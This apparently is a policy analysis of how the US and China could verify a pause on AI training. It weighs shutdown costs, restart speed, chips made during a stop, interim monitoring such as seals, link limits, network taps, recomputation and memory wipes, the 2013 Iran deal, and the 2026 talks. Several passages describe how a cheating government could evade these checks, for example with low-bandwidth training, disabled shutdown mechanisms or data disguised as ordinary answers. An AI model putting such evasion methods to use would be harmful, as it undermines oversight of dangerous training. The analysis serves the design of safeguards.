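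Rental value measures what customers pay for the chips, which can be less than the work is worth to them. If the users of the invented country's chips were willing to pay three times the going rate, a full shutdown would cost them and the owners together about $53 billion a year. Some users would also be harmed more than others. A student who loses a chatbot can use a search engine, but a hospital that has moved scan-reading to an AI service has to find radiologists. A software company whose engineers delegate most of their coding to AI agents would miss deadlines, and a government office might no longer have the staff who used to handle its paperwork. These losses would be largest in the first weeks, before people found substitutes.

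The shutdown would also end investment that assumes growing demand. CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the technology giants' planned 2026 spending on data centres, chips and computing capacity at $745 billion. It also cites an economist's estimate that US spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032 will exceed $10 trillion, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. Much of the money comes from lenders, who expect repayment whether or not the chips are on. If chip owners in the invented country had borrowed half of their chips' $40 billion value at 8%, they would owe $1.6 billion a year in interest with no revenue to pay it.

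Investors have already reacted sharply to problems smaller than a chip shutdown. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lost almost 25% of its stock-market value in one week of October 2026 as investors worried about construction delays and borrowing costs.

A shutdown would also give up the easiest gains from AI. The Semafor opinion article *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth without further development, but only with more data-centre capacity. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that any measure should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They would instead have companies move resources away from the riskiest research. Their objection to a full shutdown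 would be strong if this alternative worked between hostile governments, but moving resources is much harder to verify than cutting power.

### Who would stay on

Governments would find it hard to exempt users one by one. A hospital's requests may run on the same rack as a games company's, and cutting power to the rack would stop both. It would be easier to keep a few sites open and send essential work there.

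A fifth of the chips might be enough for most everyday text services. The DeepSeek speeds that Cankaya used to size the network taps come to about 1,500 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, 200,000 chips could produce 260,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people. If larger models ran ten times slower, each person would still get 26,000 tokens a day, or about 20,000 words. But demand has peaks, and video and AI agents need much more computing. Operators would have to ration those uses, so the shutdown would affect software companies more than people who ask occasional questions.

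Emergency services, hospitals, power grids and cyber-defence have the best claims to the open sites. Weather forecasting and drug research may also need them, because scientists run large non-AI calculations on AI chips. Some users could instead own chips within MIRI's limit. A hospital, for example, could run an existing model on two eight-chip servers, exactly 16 H100s, without declaring them. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, so one hospital would pose little risk. Thousands of hospitals with linked machines would pose a greater risk, but the draft forbids linking small groups of chips or splitting large ones to avoid the rules.

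Military sites would be the most difficult exemption. The draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities, but the automated monitoring isn't ready. For now, a government would have to admit inspectors, switch the site off, or ask its rival to tolerate an unchecked site.

### Restarting within days

Idle chips stay in place, so a government could break the seals and restart them. At a rough guess, most of a site could be running again in a day or two, after workers replaced parts that failed when the power returned. With all one million chips running, the invented country could then complete 10^26 operations in about three days. A real training run would take longer because developers need to prepare data, fix faults and test the result, but the breakout time would still be only weeks or months.

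Destroying the chips would make a breakout take much longer. MIRI estimates that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI prefers to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout. Sending parts to a third country is an intermediate option, since the delay would depend on how quickly the cheater could seize or replace them.

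A fast restart also helps the other side respond. If China turned its chips back on and the United States noticed within minutes, the United States could restart its own chips, and China's head start would be hours or days. The threat to restart would be credible because carrying it out would benefit the side that made it. The head start would be longer if only the cheater had kept its engineers and data ready. The threat is weaker from a country with few chips, which might lose the race that followed.

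### Chips made during the stop

The longer a shutdown lasts, the more chips factories can add to the stock. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which would pause advances in AI software from about 2030 while countries kept building computing power. Forethought compares the new chips to dry wood piled up beside a fire. It reads the plan as implying that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

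The danger comes from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this process about five times faster. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown 100-fold, the process would be 25 times faster (5 × 5), so an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. After a 10,000-fold increase, it would be about 600 times faster and could take less than a day.

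Forethought's argument is about chips that keep running, but it also applies to new chips that sit idle. In the plan's early years, computing power grows about fivefold a year. After a year of shutdown at that rate, the hypothetical country would have five million chips and could complete 10^26 operations in 14 hours instead of three days.

The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put nearly all of its own in Canada, so that each side could reach the other's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and stop sending the messages.

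Forethought doubts that a government would go through with it. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and the cheater might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Refusing to retaliate would save both countries' chips, and industry would press hard for that. Forethought also points out that a cheater could have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. These strong objections weaken the reply more than they weaken an ordinary shutdown, where retaliation means only switching chips back on.

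A second reply is that extra computing power can make AI safer, because developers could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in ways people can't follow. Forethought accepts this benefit and is unsure which path is safer. It adds that faster progress matters little to anyone who already thinks catastrophe is almost certain without the plan. It leans towards limiting chips first because governments can add computing power later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The safety benefit also depends on using the chips, so it is no reason to stockpile them during a shutdown.

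The simplest remedy is to limit production. MIRI's draft would let the two governments cap annual output at enough to replace old chips and expand approved uses modestly. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe a proposal to replace production of chips that can train frontier models with production of inference-only chips during a pause of perhaps ten years. AI services could then grow without adding much to the stock of chips available for training. Inference-only chips, like any new chip design, would come too late to help in the first months.

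### Who loses more, and for how long

Applying the same rule to both countries would cost the United States far more than China. Forethought reports that in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States holds 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China holds 8%. If those shares apply to the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, and an hour of use is valued at $2 per chip, a complete shutdown would cost the United States about $283 billion a year and China about $28 billion. The United States would also lose the daily use of its main advantage, computing power. If each country could instead keep the same number of chips running, the US loss would be an even larger multiple of China's.

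These costs would create pressure to reopen. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and a shutdown would threaten far more of the company's business. Owners might also demand compensation. MIRI suggests that the US government could use eminent domain when it brings chips together, as long as it pays for them. Paying rent on idle chips could reduce owners' opposition, but taxpayers in the invented country would face a visible bill of up to $17.5 billion a year. A rival could plan to comply for six months and wait for the other government to give in.

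The cost could also shorten the shutdown in a better way, by speeding up work on verification. Each day the chips are off costs the invented country $48 million, so spending an extra $500 million to finish the tools a month sooner would save $1.4 billion in shutdown costs. The companies would have thousands of engineers with less to do and halls of idle racks to test equipment on. In late 2026, the leading projects had a few servers.

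Even with more money, testing and manufacturing would take time. Owners losing millions of dollars a day would press governments to approve devices before anyone had tested them properly, and a government planning to cheat would gladly accept weak ones. The country with fewer chips would also lose less from waiting and could demand concessions in return for approving the devices.

Reopening one site at a time would limit the damage from a mistake and still give owners a reason to pay for the next set of tools, because each approved site would recover $2.4 million a day. If the monitoring at the first site failed completely, its 50,000 chips would need about 58 days to complete 10^26 operations, so inspectors would have some time to find the fault. Much of this work could begin before any agreement. A government that spent $100 million on testing now would recover the money if the testing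 shortened a later shutdown by about two days.

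## Which options could come first, and what each government would accept

The number of chips that must be shut down depends largely on how long the governments have to prepare before an agreement takes effect. With a week, they could do little besides shut chips off and rely on their own intelligence agencies. With six months, inspectors could count the chips and watch workers remove cables. Eighteen months might be enough for limiters, taps and a recomputing server. Getting both governments to agree is a separate problem. In September 2026, each publicly rejected a slowdown.

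### The order of steps in AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Countries declare their chips, and monitoring then comes in two stages. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), the plan's "Verification Plan" supplement proposes inference-only verification first and verified training afterwards. Companies in several countries then train more capable models slowly, with their research open to everyone, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

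The project chose 2029 to make the scenario concrete, but would like an earlier deal because the time remaining is uncertain. An earlier deal would leave less time to prepare equipment. *Additional research for plan a* invites others to write scenarios for plans that are less desirable than the project's own but easier to carry out. An agreement based on inspectors and unplugged cables would be one such plan.

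The project has since reconsidered where to begin. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. A month later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said it may be good to start with American rules and extend them abroad. They reason that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

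In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that, as a first step, companies regularly report how they use their computing power and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every measure short of switching chips off needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

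Dean and Larsen describe a system in which the companies would record each job's chip-hours, chip type, time, model and data, and, for research jobs, the person responsible. Every two weeks, companies would publish totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those they say do not advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. It could still save time later, because companies that already keep these records could start sending hashes of them to a rival much sooner.

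### A week's notice

If a disaster forced a deal within days, only a shutdown could stop training on declared chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Each government could quickly find most of its own large sites but would have no verified list of its rival's.

The natural option for the first week is a shutdown checked by satellite. Each government would list its AI computing sites, cut their power and let the other confirm from orbit that they were off. Each side's intelligence agencies would compare the other's list with the sites they already knew about, and a large omission would be an early sign of bad faith.

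The invented country could reopen some services fairly soon. Removing the cables between racks and reconnecting the servers within each group takes about 66,000 hours of work across 20 sites. If 200 workers started with four sites, they could finish those in under two weeks. If the deal and the inspectors' arrival took another two weeks, all of the country's sites would be offline for about four weeks, at a cost of $1.3 billion.

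The remaining network would still be fast enough for training, and purpose-built limiters would not be ready. As a stopgap, inspectors could bring ordinary network switches that run at 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second and route each group's traffic through one. A group could then load a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. With Covenant-72B's methods, training would run about eight times slower, so the four open sites could do as much training as roughly 24,000 chips at full speed. They would reach 10^26 operations in about four months, so the governments would have to install something better before then.

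### Six months' notice

After six months, inspectors could have counted and sealed the chips at all 20 sites. Workers could have removed the cables between racks, and operators could be sending hashes of their job records. A recomputing server and a full team of company auditors would probably not be ready.

Inspectors and satellites complement each other because inspectors can find extra chips inside a declared building, while satellites may find a large building that nobody declared.

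Link limits and hashed logs also complement each other. The limits slow large training runs that the operator leaves out of the log. The logs help detect training data sent off-site disguised as ordinary answers, because the operator must commit to an account of those answers, which a server can later test by recomputation.

The limits would weaken as cheaters adapted. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer guesses that developing algorithms to get around the strictest versions of such measures would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. If governments also spent a year preparing, they would have at least two years to develop verification before a cheater caught up. The guess excludes rapid AI-driven research, which is a serious exception because a government could use its declared chips to run approved models on the problem, and all of that inference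 would be lawful.

### Eighteen months' notice

Eighteen months would be enough time to train auditors and build limiters, edge taps and a recomputing server, but the taps could take 9 to 18 months, which leaves little margin. Cankaya recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration on retrofitted equipment, and says developers still need to check whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps in a realistic time.

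Taps record all data that leaves the building by cable, and recomputation then tests the operator's explanation of that data.

Bandwidth caps and memory wipes also work well together. A group capped at 100 kilobytes a second can send about 8.6 gigabytes a day, less than a third of the 27-gigabyte compressed update used earlier for a trillion-parameter model. A daily wipe would erase that update before the group finished sending it. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, the group could send three such updates between wipes, so a daily wipe helps much more when the cap is tight. A cheater could respond by sending smaller updates, though this would probably make the training somewhat worse.

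| Notice | What could be ready | Useful pairs | Main gap | Cost in the invented country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Shutdown, satellites, espionage | Shutdown and satellites | Small and hidden sites | $48 million a day |
| Six months | On-site counts, seals, cable removal, hashed logs | Inspectors and satellites; link limits and logs | Training within one group; answers nobody can yet recompute | About $230 million in the first year |
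| Eighteen months | Auditors, limiters, edge taps, recomputation, perhaps wipes | Taps and recomputation; caps and wipes | Hidden sites; very small leaks | $1–1.1 billion in the first year |

The six-month figure covers guards, chip inspectors, cable work and one day offline for each group. The eighteen-month figure also includes company auditors, side-channel protection, three-rack recomputing facilities at every site and a 2% loss of speed. Daily wipes would add about $520 million a year. Even with the wipes, the first year would cost about as much as five weeks of a full shutdown.

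### The 2013 interim agreement with Iran

Iran accepted a temporary freeze with extra inspections in November 2013. Its Joint Plan of Action with the United States, China and four other powers took effect in January 2014, initially for six months, while they negotiated a fuller deal. Iran could keep enriching uranium to 5%, enough for power-station fuel. It stopped enriching to 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade, and diluted or converted the 20% uranium it already had. It could build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, only to replace broken ones.

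IAEA inspectors gained daily access to Iran's two enrichment plants and could visit the workshops that made centrifuges. In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue. The other powers released that revenue in instalments, which they could stop if Iran broke the terms.

Much of this structure would suit an interim AI deal. Inference could continue, as low-level enrichment did, while the more dangerous activity stopped. Factories could make chips only to replace broken ones. Each government might also be more willing to sign if the first term lasted only six months.

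But enrichment is much easier to check than computing. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and they can wipe surfaces in a plant to pick up particles from forbidden work. Training leaves no residue on a chip, and an operator can switch from inference to training in minutes. Iran could also dilute its uranium while inspectors watched, whereas nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. The IAEA had also inspected Iranian sites for decades, so it already had staff, rules and earlier measurements.

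The bargain also differed because only Iran froze its programme, and the other powers compensated it. The United States and China would both have to stop training, and neither would obviously owe the other compensation. Washington could offer China chips in instalments, since it already licenses some sales of processors such as Nvidia's H200. Unlike a frozen bank account, though, delivered chips can't easily be taken back, and they would help China train models if the deal collapsed.

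The Iranian freeze lasted two years, much longer than planned. The negotiators extended it twice and reached a final deal in July 2015, but its main terms didn't take effect until January 2016. Measures chosen for a six-month AI deal might also have to hold for two years, during which a cheater could develop better low-communication training. The United States left the final Iran deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. China was a party to that deal and would have reason to ask whether good verification would keep the United States in the next one.

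### What Washington and Beijing stand to lose

The American lead is fairly small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American developers closely. Chinese developers benefit from distillation, published research and efficiency gains that American companies have already proved possible, and some steal secrets through spying.

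ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or research methods would probably shrink the US lead without eliminating it. Delaying the release of new models might preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk takes this as support for regulating without China's agreement, but josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. They may disagree partly because they have different sizes of slowdown in mind. If American companies stopped training altogether and China didn't, China would eventually move ahead, however much it had relied on copying.

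An agreement to stop training in both countries would protect the lead from this danger but expose it to theft. A rival that stole one frontier model could gain six or seven months of progress at once, so Washington has good reason to resist any check that requires companies to show inspectors their weights or training code.

Beijing fears that a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that calls for a slowdown have been seen in China as a US attempt to keep its lead. China has reason to worry, because if the United States has ten times as much computing power, a rule that lets each country run a fifth of its chips would leave the ratio at ten to one. Beijing would prefer that both countries run equal numbers of chips, which would require Washington to give up much more.

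The AI Futures Project proposes publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up. That would address China's objection better than any monitoring device could, but American companies would have to give up most of their commercial secrets. A smaller concession would be to let Chinese customers use approved American models running in American data centres. Washington could withdraw access if China cheated. Beijing might see this as dependence on its rival and ask for chips instead.

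Secrecy and cost limit which measures could come first. Neither government wants foreign auditors reading its leading developers' code, and a full shutdown would cost the United States about ten times as much as China. Counting chips at civilian sites, removing cables and exchanging hashes would expose much less than a code audit.

### Talks since September 2026

On 14 September, ten days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrails the United States needed were a strong and smart president. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI "fear-mongering" and said it would hamper global governance of the technology. Both governments were turning down the coordinated slowdown that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been urging.

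The summit did produce an agreement to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November. According to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters, the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits, and the governments would set up a communication channel. American officials now often use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the talks are broader than their name suggests.

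Trump made clear that talking with China did not mean slowing down. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not put the brakes on AI and compared the fears behind calls for a slowdown to "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said he would rather not combine the two countries' efforts, arguing that a country in the lead does not open its work to its rival.

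In November, Trump travelled to Shenzhen for his third meeting of the year with Xi. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. None of these would limit training, but the two governments could later use the channel to ask about a suspicious cable or an unexplained mismatch.

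After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement would also be hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. The leaders' clearest commitment therefore concerns a field where inspectors would probably have less access than in a commercial data centre.

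Trump also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence in a speech at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. He added that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". Public opinion is more cautious than his policy. In an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

Governments have changed course quickly before. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman for months before the 2013 agreement, while their public positions remained far apart. Preparing verification tools would also not commit either government to using them. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts.

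Panda draws on nuclear arms control to argue against planning verification around the worst case. That advice is hard to reconcile with the designs for network taps and recomputation, which assume a government that colludes with all its companies. A system that must defeat every conceivable form of cheating takes longer to build, and many of the interim options are useful only if the governments accept weaker checks. How much weaker depends on the damage successful cheating could do, which could be much greater with AI than with a few undeclared warheads.

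### Whether inference-only is the right goal

Lui warned in December 2026 against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't want researchers to drop it. She describes an alternative, training verification, which would check that permitted training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. This would let some training continue, but she concedes that it is "arguably more technically demanding".

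The politics of late 2026 lend some support to her warning. A government that refuses to slow AI at all is unlikely to accept a complete ban on training, but it might consider a high ceiling. China might also prefer a ceiling that it could grow towards. *AI 2040* itself depends on verified training for its second stage. If researchers postpone work on verifying training until inference-only verification is finished, governments could have a working ban but no safe way to relax it.

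There are also strong technical objections to allowing some training. The verifier would have to distinguish allowed changes to a model's weights from forbidden ones, instead of treating every change as a violation. A cheater could train a model up to the limit, rename it and continue, so the verifier would have to trace every model's ancestry and add up the training operations. The training site would also need fast links between racks, so the verifier couldn't restrict those links there, which is one of the few measures that could be ready in six months. Recomputing training steps to check them would require the data and code that companies most want to protect.

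A small, separate training centre would avoid some of these problems. At the speeds assumed for the invented country, 1,000 chips complete 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Even if monitoring there failed completely, the chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. The other 999,000 declared chips could stay under the inference-only rule, with their links cut. The limit would depend mostly on counting chips and guarding one building, and engineers could use the centre to test more difficult ways of verifying training.
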